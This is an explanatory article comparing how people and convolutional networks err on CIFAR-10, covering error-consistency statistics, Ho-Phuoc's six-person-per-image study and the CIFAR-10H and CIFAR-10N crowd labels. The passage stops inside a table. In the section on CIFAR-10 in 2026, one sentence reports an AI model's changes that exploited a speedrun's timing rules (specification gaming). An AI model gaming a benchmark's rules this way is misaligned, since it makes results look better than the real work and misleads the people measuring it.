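# Human and convolutional network errors on the same small benchmarks, class by class

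## How accuracy and shared errors are measured

Image classification is the task of assigning a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as cat, dog or ship. Researchers test programs on this task with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of images, each with an official answer. Many of these programs are convolutional networks, a kind of artificial neural network, and people can classify the same images. Comparing the mistakes of people and networks, class by class and image by image, can help investigate whether a network that reaches the same answers as people reaches them in the same way, which can't be determined from overall scores.

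*Can you hear me now?* (2020), a Johns Hopkins University paper on human and machine perception, points out that researchers collect human answers for more than one reason. Some want an average human accuracy so that they can say when a program has become "human-level". Others want to know whether a person and a program with about the same accuracy make different errors. Judging whether a program is human-level requires only one accuracy figure for people and one for the program, but comparing errors requires a record of who gave which answer to which picture, and more care over the conditions in which people answered.

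### What a convolutional network does

A colour image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The first layer holds a set of filters, which are small squares of weights, often three by three. The network lays each filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products, then repeats this with the same weights at every other position. This produces a map with high values wherever the image contains the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps, and so on through the network, so that later layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns. The last layer produces one score for each class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score.

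The network's weights start out random. During training, the network processes images, and the training program compares its scores with the correct labels and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the difference. After many rounds, the engineers freeze the weights and run the network on test images not used in training. Its accuracy is the share of test images it labels correctly. Unlike a person, an ordinary network with frozen weights gives the same answer to the same picture every time, regardless of when the picture appears in the test.

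### What decides a human score

"Human accuracy" on a benchmark is the result of one particular experiment, and several of the experimenter's choices can raise or lower it.

Studies differ in who takes part. Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior of Humans*, recruited 1,472 anonymous workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker did about 150 trials, and the researchers pooled the answers as if one person had given them. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, mostly used data from ten observers who each judged a whole set of images. Crowdsourcing yields many answers per image, but each worker sees too few of the images to be compared with another worker. The ten observers can be compared with one another, though they may not be typical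 of other people.

For networks, choosing the architecture and training images is the closest equivalent to choosing participants. To imitate differences between individual people, Rajalingham and colleagues trained one architecture several times, varying the random starting weights and the order of the training images. They offer this as a starting point and list other ways to imitate those differences.

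Participants also bring prior knowledge to the task. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, note that a human brain benefits from lifelong experience, while an algorithm usually learns from the stimuli of one task. People cannot set that experience aside during a test. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* gives the example of a driver looking for pedestrians, who cannot separate the search from what they already know about how pedestrians look and behave.

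Practice is easier to control. An experimenter can show people labelled examples first, or tell them after each answer whether it was right, and both resemble a network's training. Rajalingham and colleagues did neither with their human participants. People also get tired and bored during the test, and their attention lapses. If everyone saw the images in the same order, they would be tired at the same images, and their errors would coincide for a reason unrelated to vision. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend a new random order for each participant, although the order makes no difference for a network with frozen weights.

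Funke and colleagues point out that viewing time has no direct equivalent in a network that keeps no memory from one moment to the next. Experimenters often show the picture for 100 or 200 milliseconds. An eye movement takes roughly 200 milliseconds to begin, so a short exposure limits people to a single glance. Some experimenters also flash a meaningless pattern, called a mask, straight after the picture. A single glance is arguably closer than longer viewing to the one pass that an image makes through a convolutional network, but the experimenter chooses the time limit, and someone with a minute to look might well answer differently.

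Researchers can match the number of options exactly by giving people the same list of classes that the network is limited to. When the lists differ, they convert one into the other. Geirhos and colleagues gave people 16 broad categories but used networks with 1,000 narrow ones, so they averaged each network's probabilities over all the narrow classes (every breed of dog, for example) within a broad category. Rajalingham and colleagues gave people two options at a time, so they kept only the network's probabilities for those two classes and rescaled them to add up to one.

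Image size is only partly comparable between networks and people. A network receives pixel values at a known resolution, while a person views a screen from some distance, with vision that is sharp in the centre and blurry towards the edges. Experimenters also have to enlarge very small photographs so that people can view them comfortably, and the method of enlargement (hard square blocks or smooth blending) changes what people see.

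In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how test conditions affect human accuracy. Their 153 participants answered questions about pictures, a broader task than classification. Unlimited viewing raised accuracy by 8.8 percentage points over an 80-millisecond glimpse. Reading the question before seeing the picture added another 5.2 points, provided there was time to look. Picture size had a smaller effect, with a spread of 2.7 points between pictures 2.5 and 6.7 inches wide. Accuracy was 16 to 21 points lower with the original two to five answer options than with only two, partly because a blind guess is right half the time with two options and about a quarter of the time with the original sets. Kang and colleagues also read 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of this kind, and only one stated a time limit for its human participants.

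The human answer to an image can be one person's answer or a majority vote. Suppose three people each label 90% of images correctly and their slips are independent. At least two of the three are then right on 97.2% of images (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1), so voting raises the human score by about seven points even though no individual is more accurate. Voting removes individual slips but leaves errors on images that most people find hard. Networks can be combined in a similar way, in an ensemble, where several separately trained networks vote or average their scores. Comparing a human majority with a single network therefore gives the people an advantage that the network does not have.

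### Three levels of comparison

The loosest comparison uses per-class accuracy, the share of images of one true class that an observer (a person or a network) labels correctly. Ranking the classes from best to worst for each observer shows whether the same ones come last. This measure is easy to read, but an observer who answers "cat" whenever in doubt will score well on cats without being good at recognizing them. Rajalingham and colleagues correct for this with a sensitivity index, d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate). The hit rate is the share of cat images that get the answer "cat", the false-alarm rate is the share of other images that get it, and Z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. An observer who answers "cat" equally often to cats and to everything else has a d′ of zero.

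A confusion matrix is a table with a row for each true class and a column for each answer, and each cell shows how often that answer was given for that class. Correct answers lie on the diagonal, so per-class accuracy can be read from it, and every other cell shows a particular kind of error. If people and a network both often mistake cats for dogs, that is a shared confusion. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) describes two systems with almost the same accuracy but quite different confusion matrices, because one classifies bears as cats and the other classifies them as books.

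Whole matrices can look alike simply because both observers are very accurate. Most of the counts then fall on the two diagonals, so any overall measure of similarity will be high. Xu and colleagues avoid this by removing the diagonal counts and comparing, row by row, only how the errors are spread over the wrong answers. Researchers can also compare matrices from observers who judged different images, so they can use an old experiment even if only its published matrix survives.

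The strictest comparison is made image by image. Both observers judge the same images, and the researcher records whether each observer was right on each one. An image that both label wrongly is a shared error. Geirhos and colleagues trace the idea to David Green, a hearing researcher who argued in the 1960s that a theory of perception should predict the response to each individual stimulus and not just an average. Accuracy and confusion matrices both pool over images. Two observers who give the same answer to every image have the same confusion matrix, and observers with the same matrix on the same test set have the same per-class accuracies. But observers with the same per-class accuracies can have different confusion matrices, and observers with the same matrix can get different images wrong.

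### Error consistency

Counting shared errors is not enough, because two accurate observers agree on most images whatever they do. If each is right 90% of the time, they will both be right on about 81% of images by luck alone. Geirhos and colleagues therefore use Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists and doctors use to check whether two raters agree more than chance would have them do. Applied to right and wrong answers, it measures error consistency:

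κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is what two observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ would reach if their errors fell independently:

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The first product is the chance that both observers are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong. Kappa is 1 when the observers agree on every image, 0 when they agree as often as independence predicts, and negative when they agree less than that.

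Suppose a person and a network each see the same 100 pictures of cats, and each answers "cat" to 90 of them and "dog" to the other 10. Their per-class accuracies and confusion matrices are identical. Expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa depends only on how many pictures they both get wrong.

| Shared errors | Both right | Both wrong | Only one right | Observed agreement | Kappa |
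|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0.80 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 18 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 5 | 85 | 5 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |

The −0.11 in the top row is the lowest possible value for two observers who each make ten errors on 100 pictures, although it looks like mild disagreement. It occurs when the two are never both wrong on the same picture.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) explains how to interpret intermediate values of kappa. When two observers are equally accurate, kappa is the share of outcomes that one would have to copy from the other to produce their level of agreement, with the rest left to chance. In the example, a network that copied 44% of the person's hits and misses and got the rest independently would share about five errors with the person, 4.4 from copying and 0.6 from coincidence.

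Kappa is undefined when neither observer makes a mistake, because the formula divides zero by zero. When accuracy is close to 100%, there are so few errors that a single picture can change kappa substantially. With two errors each on 100 pictures, kappa is −0.02 if none coincide and 0.49 if one does. Klein and colleagues advise using at least 1,000 images per observer, an accuracy of around 75% and certainly no more than 90%, and an interval around every value, calculated by redrawing the images at random many times and recomputing kappa. Kappa also cannot reach 1 when the two accuracies differ, and mixing easy and hard classes can raise it without any closer agreement on the images within each class.

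Kappa also doesn't measure whether two observers give the same wrong answer. If the network had answered "ship" for the same ten cats that the person took for dogs, kappa would still be 1. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues compare this to a multiple-choice exam, where it is informative that two students miss the same question, but more informative that they choose the same wrong option. Their remedy, misclassification agreement, takes only the images that both observers got wrong and calculates kappa on their answers.

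A kappa between a person and a network means little by itself. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, insist on a human-human baseline, the agreement between two people on the same images. If two people reach only 0.4, nobody should expect a network to reach 0.8 with either of them. The baseline must also match the comparison. A group's average is steadier than any one member's responses, so a network might agree more with the average than one person does with another. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how vision models group visual elements, checks for this by scoring each of its ten human observers against the average of the other nine.

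### Similar errors and similar strategies

In this field, a strategy is the procedure an observer uses to get from an image to an answer. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish it from the decision rule, which is the pairing of inputs with outputs, and illustrate the difference with two sorting methods. Quicksort picks one item from a list, moves smaller items in front of it and larger ones behind, and repeats this within each part. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them. The two procedures have little in common, but they produce the same sorted list from any given list, so someone who saw only the outputs couldn't tell which one was running.

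Similar errors don't establish that two observers use a similar strategy. Funke and colleagues note that a network can score well on a large photographic benchmark using either shapes or textures. For example, a person might recognise cats by their outline while a network relies on the texture of their fur. Both would succeed on a clear photograph, and both would fail when the cat is a dark smudge that shows neither outline nor fur. Label errors, where an image's official answer is wrong, also produce shared errors, because two observers who both identify the image correctly are both marked wrong. Geirhos and colleagues at one point describe a kappa above zero as "similar strategies", but their own sorting example doesn't support that conclusion. Kang and colleagues are stricter, calling the overlaps they measured between people and models "not evidence of shared mechanisms".

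Similar errors are argued to be necessary for a shared strategy because the same procedure, applied to the same input, gives the same output, mistakes included. If a person and a network each make many errors and these coincide no more than chance predicts, it is hard to argue that they work alike. This reasoning assumes that the input is the same and that nothing else interferes with the answer. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, doubts that either is usually true. He uses the distinction in linguistics between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does on a given occasion. A fluent speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed" still knows the past tense. Similarly, a person may miss a cat because the picture vanished too soon, and a network may give an absurd label because its list contained nothing better. *On Benchmarking Human-like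 Intelligence in Machines* raises the same concern about how researchers give tasks to people and machines. Low error consistency is therefore evidence against a shared strategy only to the extent that the experimenter has matched the viewing conditions and answer options, and only if two people tested in the same way agree with each other clearly more than the person and the network do.

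## Sixty people and five networks on the CIFAR-10 test set

CIFAR-10 is a benchmark of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton assembled it from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection. Each photograph measures 32×32 pixels, so a whole cat may occupy only a few hundred pixels. Researchers train networks on 50,000 of the photographs and test them on the other 10,000, with 1,000 from each class. Krizhevsky notes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* that no two classes overlap. "Automobile" covers saloon cars and SUVs, "truck" covers only big trucks, and neither includes pickups.

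### Karpathy's test of himself

In *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011), the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy reports classifying 400 CIFAR-10 images himself, using a program he wrote to show them one at a time. He got about 94% right. A sample of 400 leaves a margin of roughly two percentage points either way, and his 24 or so errors are too few to rank the ten classes.

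Karpathy said he sometimes recognised an image by a telltale part, such as a cat's ears, and at other times went by context and colour. People's accounts of their own vision are weak evidence, but this one suggests that even one person may use more than one strategy during the test.

The best programs of the time scored about 80%. Karpathy expected further gains to be hard and put the limit at 85 to 90%, because he thought 50,000 training images were too few to cover all the poses, sizes and angles in the test. By 2015 programs had reached 95%, and he added a note calling his prediction "way off". The improvement came from better methods rather than more training images or raw computing power. Networks passed 95% with the same 50,000 images, and Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, calculates that the 2011 program with the best score, 80.5%, needed 26 times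 as much computation to train as a network that reached 94% in 2024.

### Ho-Phuoc's experiment

Ho-Phuoc (2018), in *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, had people label the entire test set. One reason was dissatisfaction with the human score that researchers usually quoted for ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. That score, an error rate of 5.1% with five guesses per image, came from one person who labelled 1,500 images. A second person labelled 258 and had an error rate of 12%. They made some of their errors because they didn't know that the right class was on the list, which is unlikely with ten classes.

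Ho-Phuoc divided the 10,000 test images into ten groups of 1,000, keeping the benchmark's stored order. Every group contained all ten classes. Sixty students took part, six to a group, and each labelled one group, so every image received six answers. Ho-Phuoc threw out the data of some students who had not followed the instructions.

The students first practised on labelled images from the training set. They could look at as many of the 50,000 as they wanted, but nobody went through them all because the classes were already familiar. In the test, they chose one of the ten classes for each image and were never told whether they were right. They had no time limit and could take a break after every 50 images, so some may have spread the work over several days. Ho-Phuoc observed that they classified most images quickly and took longer over hard ones.

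The students and the networks had the same test images, the same ten options and access to the same training images. But the networks trained on all 50,000 training images many times, while the students looked at some of them and otherwise relied on a lifetime of seeing cats and ships. The students could look at each test image for as long as they liked, so short exposure doesn't explain their errors.

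All five networks were convolutional. LeNet is an early, simple design for reading handwritten characters, and Network-in-Network is a later one that adds layers with filters one pixel wide. The other three are residual networks, in which a shortcut adds the input of a pair of layers to their output, so the pair only has to learn a correction to the input. This makes it possible to train networks with many more layers. Ho-Phuoc tested a plain residual network, the same network trained with cutout, and a wide residual network, which has more filters in each layer, also trained with cutout. Cutout blanks out a random patch of each training image.

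| Observer | Accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|
| LeNet | 80.86% |
| Network-in-Network | 89.28% |
| Average person | 93.91% |
| Residual network | 95.33% |
| Best person in each group, averaged | 95.78% |
| Residual network with cutout | 96.18% |
| Wide residual network with cutout | 96.96% |

The average is almost exactly Karpathy's score. Ho-Phuoc concludes that recent networks have surpassed people on this benchmark, and all three residual networks beat the average person. But the best network is only about level with six people voting together. At least four of the six were right on 9,574 images, and exactly three were right on another 212, where the correct answer would at least tie for first. If ties are broken at random, the vote has an expected accuracy of at least 96.8%.

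The lead may also depend on these particular 10,000 images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes a new CIFAR-10 test set of about 2,000 images, collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible. A wide residual network's accuracy fell from 95.7% on the old test set to 89.7% on the new one. Nine graduate students at Berkeley labelled only the images in each set that were hardest for networks, and on average they did slightly better on the new ones. If people's accuracy on the easier images doesn't fall either, the average person would beat that network on the new set.

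### Cats come last for everyone

People and all five networks were least accurate on the cat class. Ho-Phuoc reports that accuracy varies similarly from class to class for people and networks, and that it varies less for the better networks.

The similarity is real, but the agreement of five networks is little stronger evidence of it than the agreement of one or two would be. If each network's weakest class were random, one network would share the human one a tenth of the time, and five independent networks would all share it once in 100,000 cases. But these five learned from the same 50,000 images with the same labels, so whatever makes cats hard to tell from other animals in that collection affected all of them.

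People's difficulties were concentrated in a few classes. The classes averaged 793 images that all six people got right, with a standard deviation of 87. They averaged only 21 images that exactly three of the six got wrong, but with a standard deviation of 18, so some classes had far more of these images than others. All 29 images that nobody got right came from six of the ten classes.

Ho-Phuoc looked at those 29 images and found that the main trouble was confusion between similar classes, such as cat with dog and deer with horse, rather than blur or noise. Karpathy had also remarked on cats and dogs, which appear in many poses, sometimes with only the head in view. The choice of photographs probably makes it worse, because many of the dogs are small breeds like the Pekingese, which looks much like a long-haired cat at 32 pixels across. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* lists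 the pictures' original keywords, and about 70% of the dogs in the test set come from keywords for toy breeds and lapdogs, such as Pekingese, Maltese and Chihuahua.

Ho-Phuoc also describes the confusion matrices of the three residual networks as similar to one another and close to the human matrix, with those of LeNet and Network-in-Network somewhat further from it. But 94 to 97% of the answers in the human and residual-network matrices are correct and lie on the diagonal, so the resemblance is little evidence that the errors are alike. From the hardest images, Ho-Phuoc had the impression that the best network was less prone than people to confusing similar classes.

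### Seven levels of difficulty

Six people classified each test image, so Ho-Phuoc could examine the networks' errors by how hard people found each image, as well as by class. The number of people who misclassified an image, from zero to six, gives seven levels of difficulty.

| Level | People wrong, out of six | Images | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7,929 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 1,247 | 83% |
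| 3 | 2 | 398 | 67% |
| 4 | 3 | 212 | 50% |
| 5 | 4 | 121 | 33% |
| 6 | 5 | 64 | 17% |
| 7 | 6 | 29 | 0% |

Every network's accuracy fell as the level rose, though less steeply than people's. On level 1, the images that no person missed, the wide residual network scored 98.64%, the residual network with cutout 97.89% and the plain residual network 97.40%. Combining these figures with the overall accuracies gives a rough count of each network's errors on level 1 and on the remaining images.

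| Network | All errors | Errors on level 1 (7,929 images) | Errors on levels 2 to 7 (2,071 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 467 | 206 (2.6%) | 261 (12.6%) |
| Residual with cutout | 382 | 167 (2.1%) | 215 (10.4%) |
| Wide residual with cutout | 304 | 108 (1.4%) | 196 (9.5%) |

The best network was about seven times as likely to err on an image that at least one person had missed as on one that nobody had. If its 304 errors had been unrelated to people's, about 241 would have fallen on level 1 because that level is so large, but only 108 did. So the networks tend to err on the same images as people, which a shared weak class alone would not show. Still, those 108 errors are more than a third of the best network's total, and they fell on images that all six people who saw them recognised.

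The best residual network made 163 fewer errors than the plain one, and level 1, the images that people found easy, accounted for 98 of that reduction. Its remaining errors were therefore more concentrated on images that people found hard.

### Do networks win on hard images and lose on easy ones?

Networks outperform people on hard images but can't match them on easy ones. Ho-Phuoc takes this as a sign that people and networks recognise images differently and that networks are less reliable, and proposes level 1, the "easy" subset, as a test for future networks.

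This comparison is flawed because the same people's answers determined which images counted as easy. An image entered level 1 only if all six people got it right, so they score 100% there by definition and no network can beat them. They also score 0% on level 7 by definition, so a program that picked one of the ten classes at random would beat them by getting about three of the 29 images right. Ho-Phuoc finds it interesting that even LeNet beats people above level 3, but the human score there is fixed at 50% or less, which is easy to beat for a network that gets 81% of all images right.

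A fair comparison needs one set of people to sort the images and another to be scored on them. The published counts allow an approximate version, which leaves out one of the six people and sorts the images by the other five's answers. On average, about 8,137 images are easy, meaning that all five get them right. These are the 7,929 images of level 1 plus a sixth of the 1,247 images of level 2, or 208, where only the person left out erred. That person therefore misses 208 of the 8,137 easy images and about 402 of the other 1,863.

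| Observer | Error rate on images that five people all got right | Error rate on the other images |
|---|---|---|
| A sixth person | 2.6% | 21.6% |
| Residual network | 2.6 to 2.9% | 12.6 to 13.7% |
| Residual network with cutout | 2.1 to 2.3% | 10.4 to 11.3% |
| Wide residual network with cutout | 1.4 to 1.6% | 9.5 to 10.4% |

(The networks' rates are ranges because this calculation uses only their accuracies overall and on level 1, and assumes that accuracy falls from each level to the next.)

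The best network beats the sixth person on both hard and easy images. The plain residual network roughly matches that person on easy images and does much better on hard ones. So the first half of Ho-Phuoc's claim holds, but the second half results from how the difficulty levels were made.

A new group of people could test the claim more directly. They would support it if they correctly labeled more than 98.64% of the 7,929 easy images, which they had no part in choosing. The six-person data suggest that they wouldn't. A person misses about 3.1% of the images that three others all got right, 2.8% of those that four others got right and 2.6% of those that five others got right. The rate is falling slowly, and for a seventh person on level 1 it would probably still be above 2%, compared with 1.4% for the best network. Labels that could be used for this test already exist. *Human uncertainty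 makes classification more robust* (2019) reports 511,400 crowdsourced labels for the same 10,000 images.

Equal error rates on easy images could still have different causes. Someone who has labelled 900 tiny photographs will sometimes choose "deer" for a clear horse, and would correct the mistake on a second look. A network doesn't have such lapses, so the best network's 108 errors on level 1 must have another cause. Ho-Phuoc may well be right to suspect that something odd happens on those images, even though the comparison with 100% doesn't show it.

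### Two people also miss different images

A third of the best network's errors fell on images that nobody missed, but people also make errors on images that others get right. About 34% of one person's errors fall on images that the other five all got right. The corresponding share is between 36 and 42% for the best network, and between 45 and 50% for the plain residual network, whose overall accuracy is closest to the average person's. Networks make a larger share of their errors on images that people get right, but by this measure people differ from one another nearly as much as they differ from the best network.

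The level counts also give a human-human baseline for error consistency. Two people from the same group are both wrong on about 189 of 10,000 images, compared with 37 if their errors were independent. If everyone is treated as equally accurate, kappa is about 0.27. That is low for observers who presumably see in much the same way, so a network with a kappa of 0.2 against a person would be fairly close to the agreement between two people.

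The networks' kappa is harder to determine. A person and the best network shared at least about 58 errors, assuming the network's 196 errors on levels 2 to 7 were spread evenly, and at most about 151, assuming they all fell on the highest levels. Kappa is therefore between 0.09 and 0.30, so the network could be well outside the human range or inside it. Ho-Phuoc has released all 60 students' answers for each image, so anyone with a network's answers to the same images can calculate kappa exactly.

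Some evidence suggests that the true figure lies below the human baseline. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, the Berkeley researchers reversed Ho-Phuoc's selection by giving the nine graduate students the 500 images from the original test set that the most networks had got wrong. The students scored between 67% and 85%, with an average of 77%. That is far below 94%, so images that are hard for networks are also harder than usual for people. But on the roughly 690 images that at least two of five students in Ho-Phuoc's experiment got wrong, the sixth was right only 61% of the time. Other people's errors thus predict a person's errors better than networks' errors do, even though the Berkeley selection was more extreme, at 5% of the test set rather than 7%. The two experiments used different participants, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

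The Berkeley researchers chose the images behind the 77% because networks failed on them, so the networks' scores there are low by construction, just as people's are on Ho-Phuoc's level 7. The 77% is therefore not evidence that people outperform networks.

### Similar scores, different weaknesses

Ho-Phuoc guesses that people may try to understand the overall scene, which causes mistakes when two classes look alike, while networks may match details against the images they have learned from. A network that does this would benefit from training images that closely resemble test images. The Berkeley researchers found that about 800 CIFAR-10 test images, 8% of the total, nearly duplicate a training image, and most networks get 99 to 100% of those right. The near-duplicates can't explain much of the overall score, because even if the best network got all of them right, its accuracy on the remaining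 images would still be about 96.7%. They could matter more among the hard images, if many of those are near-duplicates.

Ho-Phuoc also ran a small test on noisy images, made by adding a random number to each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. The numbers were drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. With a standard deviation of 0.03, the best network's accuracy fell from 96.96% to 84.40%. With 0.05, it fell to 60.90%, and the accuracy of the residual network with cutout fell to 52.06%. One new participant labelled 1,000 of the images with the stronger noise and got 90.10% right.

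One person's score is weak evidence of human accuracy, and this person did not label clean images for comparison. But sampling error on 1,000 images is only about two points either way, and the 60 students' scores had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so neither comes close to explaining a gap of 29 points. The networks had trained only on clean images, and Ho-Phuoc expects that training on noisy ones would help them. This result tells us more about strategy than the shared weakness on cats does. Two observers who used the same procedure should lose accuracy together as an image gets worse, but the person lost about four points and the network 36. Other researchers have since studied such distortions with more participants and much better controls.

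### CIFAR-10 in 2026

Karpathy's 94% is one reason Jordan gives for setting 94% as the target in a contest to train a network on CIFAR-10 as fast as possible. Jordan's convolutional network, with about two million weights, reached the target in 3.29 seconds on one graphics processor. It gets that score by averaging its outputs over six slightly shifted or mirrored copies of each test image. With one view of each image it gets 93.2%, a little less than the average student. In a 2026 experiment by the research group Fulcrum, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, the AI model Claude Fable 5 found a way to reach 94% in 1.828 seconds, which Fulcrum measured after removing changes that only exploited the timing rules. Researchers also still use Jordan's network for quick experiments, as in *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong For Convolutions, But Empirically Effective* (2026), which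 compares ways of adjusting a network's weights.

The highest scores no longer come from convolutional networks. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, report 99.6% with DINOv3-7B, a transformer, which cuts the image into patches and repeatedly combines information from all of them. Its developers trained it on 1.7 billion images. Odonnat and colleagues kept its weights fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its outputs, using CIFAR-10's training images. With a different kind of noise from Ho-Phuoc's added to the test images, it still scored 93.8%, again with the classifier trained only on clean images.

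An accuracy of 99.6% leaves about 40 errors, or four per class, which is too few for a class-by-class comparison with people. The model must also have matched the official label on at least 53 of the 93 images that at least five of six people got wrong (levels 6 and 7 of Ho-Phuoc's scale). It may detect details that people miss in such small pictures, or it may have learned from 50,000 labelled examples how CIFAR-10's labellers tended to decide doubtful cases.

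## Crowd labels for CIFAR-10 and networks trained on them

Ho-Phuoc's experiment collected six answers per image, which is too few to measure how people's answers divide between cat and dog, for example. Two larger collections of human labels exist for CIFAR-10, both from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. A Princeton team introduced CIFAR-10H, which covers the test images, in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) introduced CIFAR-10N, which covers the training images, to study how well networks learn when some of their training labels are wrong.

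### Why one crowd scores 95% and the other 82%

| | CIFAR-10H | CIFAR-10N |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 10,000 (test set) | 50,000 (training set) |
| Answers per image | 51 on average | 3 |
| Workers | 2,571 | 747 |
| Images per worker | 200 | 201 on average |
| Time per image | about 4.5 seconds | about 4.7 seconds |
| Basic pay per image | 0.75 cents | 0.3 cents |
| Practice first | yes | none mentioned |
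| Check on quality | an obvious image every 20 trials | a block on workers with fixed answer patterns |
| Answers that match the official label | about 95% | about 82% |

Wei and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy to the checks in CIFAR-10H. Excluding people can't have raised accuracy much, because the Princeton team removed only 14 of the 2,571. Even if those 14 had been wrong every time, keeping them would have lowered accuracy by only about half a percentage point. Time doesn't explain the gap, since both crowds spent about as long on each image. The CIFAR-10N workers had a limit of two minutes for ten images, but most finished within one minute. That leaves the CIFAR-10H workers' practice, higher pay and knowledge that someone was checking. Picture size may also have mattered, because Wei and colleagues mention enlarging the photographs for a companion dataset but not for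 CIFAR-10N.

There is good evidence that some CIFAR-10N workers were careless. Wei and colleagues divided the images at random into ten batches of 5,000, so the batches should be about equally hard. But about 13% of the labels were wrong in the best batch and 25% in the worst. Most of that spread must come from differences between workers, and Wei and colleagues suspect that some deliberately submitted poor answers in the worst batch. They wanted realistic errors, so they kept even workers with less than 60% accuracy. It wouldn't take many careless answers to produce the overall gap. If one answer in seven were a random click, a crowd with 95% accuracy would drop to about 83%.

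A network with 90% accuracy is eight points more accurate than the CIFAR-10N workers and five points less accurate than the CIFAR-10H workers. A majority vote of the three CIFAR-10N labels is right on 91% of images, slightly more than the network. Whether the network is more accurate than people therefore depends on which of these human scores it is compared with.

*Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) describes a follow-up in which people gave probabilities for 886 of the images that had most divided the CIFAR-10H workers. The researchers never excluded anyone for low accuracy alone, because doing so would assume that the official labels are right. Selecting for accuracy would probably also make the crowd agree more with networks trained on those labels.

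### Which classes people disagree on

When CIFAR-10H workers disagree about an image, their second most common answer is usually a similar class. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) gives deer with horse and cat with dog as examples, the same pairs that Ho-Phuoc found among the hardest images.

CIFAR-10N workers also mistook animals mostly for other animals, but their most noticeable confusion was between trucks and automobiles. Wei and colleagues put the rate of swaps between these two classes at roughly 25 to 30%, far above that of other pairs. Workers also preferred "automobile" to "truck" and "horse" to "deer". CIFAR-10 counts only big trucks as trucks, and a worker without practice might not know that. Some of this confusion could therefore come from misunderstanding the labels, even when workers saw the images clearly.

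How often people disagree is harder to measure, because unanimity depends on how many people judge each image. Singh and Pakrashi report that people were unanimous on only 35.7% of the CIFAR-10H images, while eight convolutional networks were unanimous on 83.5%. They conclude that networks are often confident where people see ambiguity. But about 51 people judged each image, and a single mistaken click ends unanimity. If no image were ambiguous and everyone misclicked 2% of the time, all 51 would still agree on only 36% of images (0.98⁵¹). In Ho-Phuoc's study, only six students judged each image, and all six were correct on 79% of the same test set, close to the networks' figure.

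Other measures are less sensitive to a single mistake. The Princeton team found that about 30% of the images accounted for most of the disagreement. Singh and Pakrashi also ranked images by how uncertain the networks were and by how much people's answers varied. On CIFAR-10H and a benchmark of facial expressions, the correlations between these rankings were from 0.24 to 0.55, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. These correlations are better evidence for Singh and Pakrashi's conclusion than the unanimity figures.

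*How many labelers do you have?* (2022) reports a very different figure, with unanimous labels on more than 80% of CIFAR-10H images. The researchers had turned each image into ten yes-or-no questions, one per class, and may have counted unanimous answers to those questions instead. That would raise the figure, because nearly everyone agrees that an unclear image of a cat does not show a ship.

### Training on the spread of human answers

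A network normally learns from one label per image. If 40 people call an image a cat and 10 call it a dog, the training program can instead use a target of 0.8 for cat and 0.2 for dog, known as a soft label. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy between people's answers and the network's probabilities:

cross-entropy = −Σ p(class) × log q(class)

Here p is the share of people who chose a class, q is the probability that the network gives that class, and the sum runs over all ten classes. Cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions match, and it rises sharply when the network gives almost no probability to a class that many people chose.

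The Princeton team trained eight convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10H, once with soft labels and once with the official ones. They trained each network on 9,000 of the 10,000 images and tested it on the 50,000 ordinary training images. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5%. On photographs from another collection, chosen to be less like CIFAR-10 (such as gazelles for the deer class), accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. Networks trained with soft labels were also much less confident when they were wrong. *How many labelers do you have?* reports that as the number of labels per image grew, learning from all of them reduced errors more than learning from their majority vote.

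In a second experiment, the Princeton team started with networks already trained on the 50,000 ordinary images and trained them further on CIFAR-10H images. They then compared the networks' probabilities with people's answers on images held back from this extra training. These are the results for VGG, an older convolutional design:

| Labels used in the extra training | Cross-entropy with people's answers |
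|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.71 |
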